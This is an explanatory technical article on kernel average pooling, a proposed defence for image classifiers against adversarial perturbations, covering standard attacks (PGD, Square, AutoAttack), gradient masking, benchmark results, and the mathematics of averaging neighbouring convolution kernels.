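# Averaging Groups of Hidden Units in One Network as a Defence against Adversarial Perturbations

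## Adversarial perturbations, hidden units and ensembles

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a machine-learning model, chosen to make the model give a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. The altered picture usually looks the same to a person, but a network that labelled the original "horse" may label the altered copy "truck". Researchers have published hundreds of defences over the past decade, and stronger attacks have broken many of them. One proposed defence takes an old statistical method, averaging many imperfect predictors, and applies it inside a single network. It groups hidden units (the network's internal elements) that detect nearly the same thing and passes on only each group's average.

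### What a convolutional layer computes

A neural network for images is a stack of layers, each of which turns one grid of numbers into another. A hidden unit is an element inside the stack that computes one number from the layer below. Most of the work on this defence uses convolutional networks, in which many hidden units share the same weights.

Take a grey picture whose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a small grid of weights:

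$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The layer places the grid over a patch of nine pixels, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it, and adds up the products. If the right-hand column of the patch is white and the rest is black, the sum is 3. If the white column is on the left instead, the sum is −3, and an even grey patch gives 0. Such a grid of weights is called a kernel, and this one detects vertical edges with dark on the left and bright on the right. The layer computes this sum at every position in the picture, and the sums form a new picture, called a channel, with high values wherever the original has such an edge.

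A layer with 64 kernels produces 64 channels. A kernel in the next layer takes a small patch of all 64 as input, so it can detect combinations of edges, such as corners, and later layers build on those. Between layers the network applies a nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer gives one score per class, called a logit, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, which is close to zero when the correct class $y$ gets a probability $p_y$ close to 1.

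### Perturbations and budgets

An attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by changing the image. Bashivan, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Kernel Ensembles with Kernel Average Pooling*, the paper that proposed averaging kernels as a defence, write the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{t \in \mathcal{B}(x,\epsilon)} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(t), y)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $\mathcal{B}(x,\epsilon)$ is the set of all images within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, where $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The attacker wants a wrong label but optimizes the loss instead, because labels change in jumps and so provide no useful gradient.

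There are several ways to measure the distance between two images. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The usual test dataset is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, frog and ship, and the usual L-infinity limit on it is 8/255. Image files store each red, green and blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker may change every value at once by up to 8, about 3% of the range.

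The L2 norm of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 image holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and the usual L2 limit is 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. Within that limit, an attacker can change every value by only 2.3 steps out of 255, or a single value by half its range. An L-infinity perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.7, so L2 at 0.5 is generally the milder test. Robust accuracy measured under one norm should not be compared with robust accuracy measured under the other.

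### Three attacks

An attacker with full access to the network can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which tells, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise the loss and how steeply. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses this over and over. It starts at a random point within the budget, moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back whatever has gone over budget, and repeats:

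$$x^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{Proj}\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x^{(k)}), y)\right)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and for L-infinity the projection is clipping. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presents PGD as a multi-step version of an older single-step attack. The edge kernel above shows how small changes add up. If a higher output from it raised the loss, PGD would brighten the three pixels under the +1 weights and darken the three under the −1 weights. With a budget of 8/255, this would raise the output by up to 6 × 8/255, or about 0.19, while changing each pixel by at most about 3% of the full range.

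The Square attack needs no gradients, only the class scores the network returns for submitted images. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, based it on random search. At each step, the attack shifts the pixels inside a randomly placed square, queries the network, and keeps the change only if the loss went up. The side of the square shrinks on a fixed schedule, as *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) describes, and every step uses the full perturbation budget. The attack often needs thousands of queries per image, but flat or misleading gradients do not hinder it.

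*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a package of four attacks with no settings to tune, because researchers kept testing their defences with badly tuned PGD. One problem was PGD's fixed step size. Another was that its loss levels off after a few iterations, so a large number of steps is little evidence that an attack is strong. Two of the four attacks are therefore versions of PGD that set their own step size. They start with steps of twice the perturbation budget, halve them when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss or when the best loss has stalled, and then resume from the best image found so far. One maximises the cross-entropy and the other a ratio of differences between class scores. The third attack, FAB, also uses gradients and looks for the smallest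 change that flips the label. The fourth, Square, uses no gradients and makes 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as robust under AutoAttack only if all four of its attacks fail on that image. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and got a lower robust accuracy than the papers reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They offer AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

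### Accuracy under attack, and the current best

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack with a stated budget. Robust accuracy has to be reported with the attack used, because it counts the images on which that attack failed, and a better attack can only lower it.

RobustBench, the public leaderboard for adversarial robustness, lists a conventionally trained network with 94.78% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.0% under AutoAttack with L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255.

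Adversarial training is the defence that has held up best. During training, the developer attacks each batch of images with the network's current weights and then updates the weights to classify the attacked images correctly. In symbols this puts a minimisation around the attacker's maximisation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

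Adversarial training takes more computing time than normal training and lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that one training iteration with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computing time as a normal one. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard with undefended networks of the same or a closely related architecture and found the robust ones 7.6 points less accurate on average on unaltered images.

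The model from the 2017 paper has 44.04% robust accuracy on RobustBench. In April 2026 the top entry was a network by Bartoldson and colleagues, trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images, with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports slightly higher accuracy, at 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean, for a model that the April leaderboard does not include. A robust accuracy of 75.28% is also cited for MeanSparse, a method that adds a layer to the Bartoldson network, but that figure comes from AutoAttack alone. RobustBench records 73.10% when the attacker computes gradients through a smooth substitute for the added layer. About 75% is therefore the benchmark for other results at this budget.

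The right ceiling for accuracy on perturbed images is below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate from their scaling curves that adversarial training levels off near 90%. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on images perturbed to fool the network. The attack had changed roughly a tenth of the images so much that their original labels no longer fitted.

### Gradient masking

A defence can score well because it is robust or because it makes the gradients that the attack relies on less useful. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) defines gradient masking as the case where the local gradient does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Gradient attacks then miss adversarial examples that still exist.

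Gradient masking can happen by accident. When a network is extremely confident, $p_y$ is so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks towards zero, and limited numerical precision rounds it to exactly zero. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence by dividing all its class scores by a constant, which doesn't change the classifier's decisions. Before the division, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD made almost no progress. Afterwards, the same attack gave a lower and much more accurate estimate of robustness. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) attributes a good deal of overestimated robustness to such rounding. Randomness inside the network is another cause, since each run then yields a different gradient. The standard remedy is to average the gradient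 over many runs, which is called expectation over transformation.

The best-known warning sign that a gradient attack has failed is a gradient-free attack that beats it. An attacker who can see the weights has all the information available to one who sees only the scores, so the Square attack should not find adversarial examples that a competent gradient attack misses. If it does, the gradient attack has failed through masking or poor tuning, and the robust accuracy measured with it is too high. A clear example on RobustBench is k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Its robust accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack, but fell to 7.40% in an evaluation that restarted Square 30 times. By contrast, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that on its adversarially trained models FAB and Square found nothing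 beyond what the two PGD variants had already found, as expected when gradient attacks work properly.

A defence can pass this check and still be less robust than it appears. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) tested a randomized network without adversarial training and measured 76.63% accuracy under a version of AutoAttack made for random models, against 81.81% under Square. The attack with full access to the model lowered accuracy more than the black-box attack, as it should. But perturbations computed on an unrelated network and transferred to this one lowered accuracy further, to 70.59%. It is a warning sign when an attack without access to the model beats one with full access, and the 76.63% is therefore not a reliable measure of the network's robustness. Transferred perturbations also helped lower the accuracy of a defence that RobustBench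 lists at 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20%. Those perturbations came from the model the defence was built on.

Other checks examine the attack more directly. Zhang and colleagues plot the loss over a small slice of image space around a test picture. If the surface is jagged and full of local dips, following the slope will not work. They also use a unit test from earlier work, which retrains the network's last layer so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack. Any failure to find an example is therefore due to the attack. An automated screen in *Auto-ART* (2026) flagged 11 of 12 set-ups already known to mask gradients, a good score on a very small sample. None of these checks replaces an adaptive attack, which someone designs for a particular defence after studying how it works.

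### Why average at all

Averaging predictors is much older than adversarial examples. A decision tree, which classifies inputs through a chain of yes-or-no questions, is a typical unstable predictor because changing a few training cases may produce quite a different tree. Bagging trains many trees, each on its own random resample of the data, and averages their predictions or takes a vote. A random forest also restricts each question to a random subset of the input features, so that the trees differ more. The combined prediction varies less than a single tree's, but only if the trees make different mistakes, which then partly cancel.

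The same recipe works with neural networks, but ten networks take about ten times as much computation to train and run as one. Dropout gets part of the benefit from a single network. For each batch of training images, it switches off a random portion of the hidden units, so each batch trains a different thinned network. A layer of $n$ units has $2^n$ possible thinned versions, all of which share their weights. At test time every unit is on, with its output scaled to match, and the result approximates an average over the thinned networks, so in this sense a network trained with dropout is already an ensemble. Bashivan and colleagues note that dropout often helps on ordinary test images but does much less against adversarial perturbations.

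Both a forest and a set of networks average their members' predictions. Bashivan and colleagues suspect that averaging at this stage is too late. They argue that separately trained networks may each come to rely on fragile features of the image, which would let an attacker find weaknesses common to all of them. They propose averaging earlier, at the level of features. Suppose a layer has nine detectors for dark-to-bright vertical edges, with slightly different weights. The next layer receives only the mean of the nine and computes its own features from such means, and those features are averaged in turn. They call the layer that does the averaging kernel average pooling. They hope that even when a perturbation can greatly change one edge detector's output, it will be harder to change the average of its group.

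## Kernel average pooling and how it forms groups

Many image networks use average pooling, which replaces each small patch of a channel with the patch's mean so that the output depends less on exactly where an edge lies. PyTorch's *AvgPool2d*, for example, averages over height and width within each channel. Kernel average pooling (KAP) instead averages the outputs of several kernels at the same position in the image.

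### The averaging step

Suppose the kernels of a layer stand in a row, and let $z_l$ be the output of kernel $l$ at some position in the image. In one dimension, Bashivan and colleagues define the averaged outputs as

$$\bar z_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{l=Sk-\frac{K-1}{2}}^{Sk+\frac{K-1}{2}} z_l$$

Here $K$, an odd number, is the width of the window, and the stride $S$ is the distance between the centres of successive windows.

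If five kernels have outputs (2, −1, 5, 0, 3), with $K=3$ and $S=1$, the second output becomes the mean of the first three numbers, (2 − 1 + 5)/3 = 2. The first kernel has no neighbour on its left, and the layer leaves missing neighbours out of the average, so the first output becomes (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. The full result is (0.5, 2, 1.33, 2.67, 1.5), which has a narrower range than the original outputs.

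PyTorch fills the missing places at the ends with zeros and by default counts those zeros in the mean, which here would give the wrong values, 0.33 at the left end and 1 at the right. An option excludes the zeros from the mean.

The stride $S$ determines whether groups overlap. With $K=S=3$, the windows lie side by side, so each kernel belongs to only one group and nine kernels give three outputs. With $K=3$ and $S=1$, each group is a kernel and its neighbours, so the groups overlap. Nine kernels then give nine outputs, and each kernel except those at the ends contributes to three of them.

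### From a row to a sheet

A layer with 64 channels produces 64 numbers at each image position. The two-dimensional version of KAP arranges them in an 8 by 8 square, replaces each number with the mean of the 3 by 3 block around it, and flattens the square back into 64 numbers. If the channels fill the square row by row, starting from 0, then channel 20 is in the third row and fifth column, and its output becomes the mean of channels 11, 12, 13, 19, 20, 21, 27, 28 and 29. Of the 64 kernels, 36 have a full block of nine, the 24 along the edges have six, and the four in the corners have four.

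KAP does the same at every position in the image, so the image keeps its size. It has no trainable weights of its own. The network's weights start out random, so before training a channel's place on the sheet is unrelated to what it detects, and channels 20 and 21 are no more alike than any other two. Training therefore has to produce the nine detectors for the same edge described earlier.

### Why neighbouring kernels become alike

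Training moves each kernel's weights a small step against the gradient of the loss. Consider one image position with input patch $x$, where kernel $l$ has weights $w_l$ and output $z_l = w_l \cdot x$. In an ordinary layer the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_l} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_l}\, x$$

All kernels take the same patch $x$ as input, so their gradients differ only in the number that multiplies $x$, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to that kernel's output. Nothing makes this number similar for channels 20 and 21.

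With averaging, $z_l$ affects the loss only through the averages that include it. For $S=1$ and a kernel away from the ends, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_l} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=l-\frac{K-1}{2}}^{l+\frac{K-1}{2}} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \bar z_k}\, x$$

(The last line of the derivation by Bashivan and colleagues leaves out the factor $1/K$. This doesn't change the direction of the gradient, but it makes it $K$ times too large.)

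For $K=3$, the gradient of kernel 3 contains the terms for averages 2, 3 and 4, and that of kernel 4 contains the terms for averages 3, 4 and 5. When one subtracts the first from the second, everything cancels except two terms, one from each end:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_{l+1}} - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_l} = \frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \bar z_{l+\frac{K+1}{2}}} - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \bar z_{l-\frac{K-1}{2}}}\right) x$$

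A real convolutional layer adds up such gradients over all image positions and all images in the batch, and the same cancellation holds for the sum.

For example, suppose the derivatives at six adjacent outputs in the middle of a long row are 3, −3, 6, 0, −6 and 3. Without averaging, the four kernels in the middle would get updates proportional to −3, 6, 0 and −6, so two neighbours could move in opposite directions. With averaging, the updates are proportional to 2, 1, 0 and −1, so each kernel moves almost as its neighbour does.

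If the derivatives at different outputs were unrelated and equally variable, the correlation between kernel updates would be 2/3 for adjacent kernels, 1/3 for kernels two apart, and zero for kernels three or more apart. On a sheet with 3 by 3 windows, side-by-side kernels share six of their nine terms, and diagonal neighbours share four.

Kernels that receive similar updates can still differ, because each starts from its own random weights. For the kernels to become similar, the shared updates must become large relative to those starting weights, or something must remove the starting weights. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, can gradually remove differences that the gradient does not renew. The derivation therefore gives a strong tendency towards similar neighbours, but how similar they become also depends on the training settings.

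The loss contains no term that rewards similarity. Some other topographic networks (networks whose similar units lie close together on a sheet) are trained with such a term. For example, *Improved robustness and functional localization in topographic CNNs through weight similarity* (2025) includes a model trained to maximise the similarity between the weights of immediate neighbours.

### Why they do not become identical

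Separate groups, with $S=K$, would make the kernels within each group redundant. The next layer receives only the mean of each group, so a layer of 63 kernels in separate groups of three can compute nothing that 21 ordinary kernels couldn't. All the kernels in a group also get exactly the same gradient, because they contribute only to that mean. Under plain gradient descent, the differences between them therefore stay as they were at the start. With weight decay, those differences shrink towards zero, and the group ends up as $K$ copies of one kernel.

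Overlap prevents this. For $K=3$ and $S=1$, two adjacent averages differ by

$$\bar z_{k+1} - \bar z_k = \frac{z_{k+2} - z_{k-1}}{3}$$

If all the kernels were identical, the next layer would get the same number from every channel, and the network couldn't classify much with that. To lower the loss, training has to make the averages differ, which requires kernels three places apart to differ. Those kernels share no gradient terms, so they can diverge, while the kernels between them share terms with both. The kernels therefore change gradually along the row, with no boundary between groups.

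### The maps that form

Bashivan and colleagues examined trained kernels at their positions on the sheet and found that neighbours detect edges at slightly different angles, with the angle changing gradually across the sheet. Averaging neighbours therefore combines detectors of nearly the same feature, as the defence requires.

Ordinary networks don't show this order. In *Credit-Based Self Organizing Maps*, a later paper from the same laboratory, Dehghani, Qian and colleagues (2025) laid out the first-layer kernels of ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, on an 8 by 8 sheet and found no regular relationship between position and preferred orientation. This is expected because exchanging two channels of an ordinary layer, along with the weights applied to them, leaves the network's output unchanged.

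In *Local lateral connectivity is sufficient for replicating cortex-like topographical organization*, Qian, Dehghani and colleagues (2024) added pooling over kernels to every layer of a ResNet-18 and trained it on ImageNet with classification error as the only loss. They tried the plain mean, a Gaussian version that gives nearer kernels more weight, and a "Mexican-hat" version that weights the surround differently from the centre. When they showed the network striped patterns, preferences for orientation, stripe width and colour changed smoothly across the sheet of kernels, and the similarity of two kernels fell exponentially with the distance between them. Deeper layers developed patches selective for faces, bodies or scenes.

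This is limited evidence for KAP alone, because the window started large and shrank during training, which let coarse order form before fine order, and each layer's sheet also carried over activations from the layer before. Local agreement was also only moderate. About 60% of the orientation differences within a pooled neighbourhood were below 45 degrees, but evenly spread random preferences would give about 50%, since two orientations can differ by at most 90 degrees. The detectors in a large group in such a network are therefore only loosely similar. Those in the original layer's small windows should be more alike, judging by how quickly similarity falls with distance.

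Orientation preferences form a circle, because an edge turned by 180 degrees has the same orientation, and a circle does not fit onto a flat sheet without a break somewhere. In the visual cortex of primates, this produces pinwheels, points around which cells for all orientations are arranged like the blades of a fan. A 3 by 3 window centred on such a point would average kernels that have little in common.

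Pooling by the maximum of neighbouring responses, instead of their mean, can also produce ordered maps. *Pooling strategies in V1 can account for the functional and structural diversity* describes a predictive-coding model that pools this way and developed regions of smoothly changing orientation, with pinwheel-like breaks between them. The gradient argument above depends on the mean, so it can't fully explain why pooling over neighbours puts kernels in order. But it does account for average pooling, and the maps from KAP networks match its prediction.

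### One convolution with averaged weights

Convolution only multiplies and adds, and so does averaging. For a full window of $K$ kernels, the two steps therefore combine into one:

$$\bar z_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_l w_l \cdot x = \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_l w_l\right)\cdot x$$

The mean of nine kernels' outputs is exactly the output of a single kernel whose weights are the mean of theirs. After training, the developer can therefore replace the original weights with these averages and delete the averaging layer. The network then gives the same outputs, up to rounding, and takes the same compute to run as an ordinary one.

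This makes the word "ensemble" somewhat misleading for a single layer. A group of kernels can be replaced by one kernel of the same size, whereas the trees of a random forest can't be merged into one tree of the same size because each makes its own chain of decisions. At test time, a group of nine kernels is a single detector equal to their mean, so there are no separate mistakes to cancel. If this detector is hard to fool, an ordinary network with the same weights is equally hard to fool.

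The averaging can be folded into the convolution only because nothing comes between them. If three kernels output 2, −1 and 5, their average is 2, and replacing negatives with zero afterwards changes nothing. If negatives are replaced first, the −1 becomes 0 and the average is 2.33. A single kernel followed by the same nonlinearity can't reproduce this second calculation for all inputs unless the kernels in the group are positive multiples of one another.

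### What the layer can and cannot express

Every KAP layer has an ordinary equivalent. Whether every ordinary layer has a KAP equivalent depends, oddly, on the size of the sheet.

In the earlier example, the outputs (2, −1, 5, 0, 3) had the averages (0.5, 2, 1.33, 2.67, 1.5). The outputs (3, −2, 5, 1, 2) have exactly the same averages. The two rows differ by (1, −1, 0, 1, −1), which averaging removes because any three adjacent numbers in it add up to zero, as do the two at each end.

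The same happens in a row of eight. Apart from the division in each row, which has no effect on what gets erased, averaging with $K=3$ multiplies the outputs by a matrix with ones on the diagonal and directly beside it:

$$T_8=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&\cdots&0\\1&1&1&\cdots&0\\0&1&1&\cdots&0\\\vdots&&&\ddots&\vdots\\0&0&0&\cdots&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of a matrix are the factors by which it scales certain patterns without otherwise changing them. A physics paper that uses this same matrix, *Towards objectivity of classical reference frames in quantum mechanics* (2025), gives them for size $n$ as

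$$\lambda_r = 1 + 2\cos\left(\frac{r\pi}{n+1}\right), \qquad r = 1,\dots,n$$

For $n=8$ and $r=6$, the angle is 120 degrees and its cosine is −1/2, so the eigenvalue is zero. The sine formula in *The Eigen-Problem for Some Special Near-Toeplitz Centro-Skew Tridiagonal Matrices* (2011) gives the matching pattern, which is (1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0, 1, −1) up to a constant factor. No other $r$ gives zero, so the matrix has rank 7.

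Averaging over 3 by 3 blocks is the same as averaging along the rows of the sheet and then along its columns, so the combined 64 by 64 matrix has rank 7 × 7 = 49, and averaging removes 15 independent patterns over the sheet. In a layer whose 3 by 3 kernels read 64 input channels, each kernel has 576 weights and the layer has 36,864. After averaging, only 49 × 576 = 28,224 independent combinations of these weights have any effect. The other 8,640 combinations also get no gradient, because the gradient passes back through the same averaging.

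So an 8 by 8 KAP layer is slightly less expressive than an ordinary layer with 64 kernels. There is no obvious reason why losing these particular patterns should help against an attacker. The loss is a side effect of using a flat window on rows of eight. A row of $n$ kernels loses a pattern only when $n+1$ is a multiple of three, which is true of rows of 2, 5, 8 or 32 but not of 4 or 16. Weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ instead of three equal ones would avoid the problem at every size, because no eigenvalue would then be zero.

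When the averaging matrix $A$ is invertible, as it is for 256 kernels on a 16 by 16 sheet, a KAP layer can reproduce any ordinary layer exactly. If the ordinary layer has weights $V$, with one row per kernel, the KAP layer can store $W = A^{-1}V$, which averaging turns back into $V$. Every undefended, easily fooled network therefore has a KAP counterpart that is just as easy to fool, so any benefit must come from the weights that training finds.

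One can work out how averaging steers training. A gradient step changes the stored weights by $-\eta A^{\top}\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial V$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The weights that matter to the rest of the network are the averaged ones, and they change by

$$\Delta V = -\eta\, A A^{\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial V}$$

The factor $AA^{\top}$, which an ordinary layer lacks, smooths each update over the sheet twice. In a long row with $K=3$, one averaging keeps 95% of the size of a weight pattern that repeats every 16 kernels. Two keep 90%, so the layer learns that pattern at 90% of the normal speed. It learns a pattern that repeats every six kernels at 44% of the normal speed and one that repeats every four at 11%, and it does not learn one that repeats every three. Under plain gradient descent without weight decay, KAP is therefore the same as an ordinary convolution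 that starts from smoothed weights and smooths every update.

Weight decay also discourages the patterns that averaging suppresses. On the 16 by 16 sheet, averaging reduces the most suppressed pattern to about 0.15% of its size. For this pattern to appear at normal strength in the averaged weights, the stored weights would have to contain it at more than 600 times that strength, and weight decay penalises large weights. Training could reach such a solution, but it is very unlikely to.

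The restriction can lower accuracy on ordinary images. Qian and colleagues report 53% accuracy on ImageNet for their Gaussian version, against 69.57% for the plain ResNet-18. Their network also had the changes to window size and padding, so the gap does not measure how much accuracy is lost with a fixed 3 by 3 mean. But it suggests that a strong preference for smooth maps keeps training away from some weights that are good for classification.

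### The full block

Bashivan and colleagues build their networks from blocks with five steps, in this order:

1. Add random noise to the block's input during training.
2. Apply the convolution.
3. Average neighbouring kernels on the sheet.
4. Normalise, which brings each channel to a standard mean and spread.
5. Apply the nonlinearity.

Averaging makes outputs smaller, especially where the kernels in a window disagree, but the normalisation that follows scales them back up. For example, the mean of nine unrelated outputs of equal spread has a third of that spread, and normalisation would then multiply it by three. Averaging therefore protects against a perturbation only if it shrinks the response to the perturbation more than the response to the actual image.

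The noise is added before the convolution, so all the kernels in a window receive the same noisy patch, and the output is the averaged kernel applied to that patch. Averaging within a single block therefore doesn't cancel the noise, as it partly would if separate noise were added to each kernel's output. The noise can still influence training, because it raises the loss when the averaged kernels respond strongly to it. But this effect depends only on the averaged weights, so it can't favour any particular way of dividing them among the members of a group.

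With the noise off and the normalisation fixed after training, the block reduces to a convolution, a constant scaling and shift of each channel, and the nonlinearity. An attacker can compute its gradient in the usual way. Unlike a layer that keeps only the largest activations, the averaging introduces no jumps or flat regions that would give PGD misleading gradients.

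## What averaging does to random noise and to a chosen perturbation

Bashivan and colleagues base their case for averaging on a standard result. If $K$ predictors make uncorrelated errors with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the error of their mean has variance $\sigma^2/K$, so the mean of nine predictors is typically off by a third as much as a single predictor. A kernel group fits these assumptions less well than a random forest does, because its members resemble one another. An attacker also doesn't choose perturbations at random.

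### Correlated errors

If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their sum contains $K$ terms of size $\sigma^2$ and $K(K-1)$ terms of size $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $K^2$ gives the variance of the mean:

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

Only the second part shrinks as the group grows.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Variance with 9 kernels | Typical error with 9 kernels | Variance with unlimited kernels |
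|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 σ² | 0.33 σ | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 σ² | 0.75 σ | 0.5 σ² |
| 0.9 | 0.91 σ² | 0.95 σ | 0.9 σ² |

At a correlation of 0.9, nine kernels reduce the typical error by less than 5%, and a thousand would hardly do better.

The kernels' weights determine $\rho$. Suppose the noise $n$ in an image patch has independent entries with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each kernel's weight vector has length 1. The noise changes the output of kernel $l$ by $w_l \cdot n$, which has variance $\sigma^2$. The correlation between this change and the change in kernel $j$'s output is $w_l \cdot w_j$, which is also the usual measure of how similar the two kernels are. Kernels that detect nearly the same thing therefore have nearly the same error. KAP training makes neighbouring kernels alike, so averaging them loses much of the variance reduction that the $\sigma^2/K$ formula predicts.

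The same applies to an attacker's perturbation, which, like the training noise in a KAP block, reaches all the kernels through the same patch.

### The worst perturbation for an averaged kernel

A perturbation $\delta$ changes the averaged output by $\bar w \cdot \delta$, where $\bar w$ is the mean of the weight vectors. Under an L2 budget of $\epsilon$, the attacker causes the largest shift, $\epsilon\|\bar w\|$, by pointing $\delta$ along $\bar w$.

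To see how averaging affects this length, split each kernel into a useful part that the whole group shares and a remainder of its own:

$$w_l = c\,u + \sqrt{1-c^2}\; r_l$$

Here $u$ is a vector of length 1 for the shared pattern, such as a dark-to-bright edge, and $c$ is the weight each kernel gives it. The vectors $r_l$ also have length 1 and are at right angles to $u$ and to each other. They stand for whatever else a kernel happens to respond to, perhaps a faint checkerboard in one and a bright corner in another. Averaging leaves the shared part alone and shrinks the remainders, so

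$$\|\bar w\| = \sqrt{c^2 + \frac{1-c^2}{K}}$$

This is the square root of the noise formula with $\rho = c^2$ and $\sigma = 1$.

When $c = 0.5$, a single kernel's output shifts by at most 1 per unit of perturbation budget, and the average of nine shifts by at most 0.58. An edge of strength 1 contributes 0.5 to the output in both cases, so averaging raises the ratio of signal to worst shift from 0.5 to 0.87. The ratio cannot exceed 1, however many kernels are averaged. It also equals the length of the perturbation needed to cancel the edge's contribution. At a ratio of 1, the attacker would have to remove the edge from the picture, and the detector's low output would then be correct.

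The gain from averaging depends on how different the kernels are. With $c = 0.9$, averaging nine kernels raises the ratio only from 0.90 to 0.99. With $c = 0.1$, it nearly triples the ratio, from 0.10 to 0.29, but the averaged detector is still poor.

Testing the average with a perturbation aimed at one kernel overstates its robustness. With $c = 0.5$, the best perturbation against kernel 1 shifts that kernel by 1 per unit of budget and each of the other eight by 0.25, so the average moves by only 0.33. But the best perturbation against the average shifts all nine kernels by 0.58 in the same direction, so the average also moves by 0.58. Averaging reduces the largest possible shift from 1 to 0.58 because the attacker has to compromise between the kernels, but it doesn't make their errors independent.

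Random noise has much less effect than either chosen perturbation. For a kernel with $d$ weights, a random perturbation of the same length typically shifts the averaged output by $\|\bar w\|/\sqrt d$ per unit of budget. A kernel that reads 64 channels through a 3 by 3 window has 576 weights, so the attacker's perturbation shifts the output about 24 times as far as a typical random one. Averaging reduces both shifts by the same factor, so this ratio doesn't change.

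Under an L-infinity constraint, the worst shift per unit of budget is the sum of the absolute values of the averaged weights. This sum can't exceed the mean of the same sums for the individual kernels. The gap depends on how often the kernels' weights have opposite signs.

### Shared weaknesses

So far the shared part has been entirely useful. Suppose instead that every kernel also gives weight 0.5 to a fragile pattern $v$, a faint texture that correlates with the right class in the training images but that an attacker can easily add or remove. Averaging keeps $v$, as it keeps $u$, because every kernel shares it. The ratio of signal to worst shift is now 0.67 with nine kernels, and it approaches 0.71 instead of 1 as the number of kernels grows.

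There is reason to expect the kernels in a group to share weaknesses, because they share gradient terms and so all learn the same things from them, useful or fragile. Much of the remaining difference between kernels may be left over from their random starting weights. Averaging is therefore good at removing sensitivities specific to one kernel, but those may not be the ones that matter most to an attacker.

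### Could an ordinary network do the same?

An ordinary layer can have the same averaged weights, and the next layer can average nine similar channels itself. KAP is therefore useful only if normal training would not find such weights.

Noise during training complicates this comparison because it also favours weights with a small worst shift. For a single linear unit with a squared-error loss and target $y$, the expected loss under noise is

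$$\mathbb{E}_n\left[(w\cdot(x+n)-y)^2\right] = (w\cdot x-y)^2 + \sigma^2\|w\|^2$$

The last term penalises the length of the weight vector, which is also the largest shift that an L2 perturbation can cause per unit of budget. Training an ordinary convolution with noise penalises this length too. Isolating the effect of averaging therefore requires comparing a KAP network with an ordinary network trained with the same noise.

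Normalisation doesn't change the ratio between the signal and the worst shift. It scales the outputs back up after averaging has made them smaller, but it multiplies both quantities by the same constant. Suppose the outputs in the $c = 0.5$ example vary from image to image mainly because some images contain the edge. Averaging doesn't change this variation, so normalisation scales a single kernel and an average of nine equally, and the average keeps its smaller worst shift. If unrelated image content causes most of the variation, normalisation cancels the reduction in the worst shift but makes the edge signal 1.7 times as strong as for one kernel. The ratio is 0.87 in both cases.

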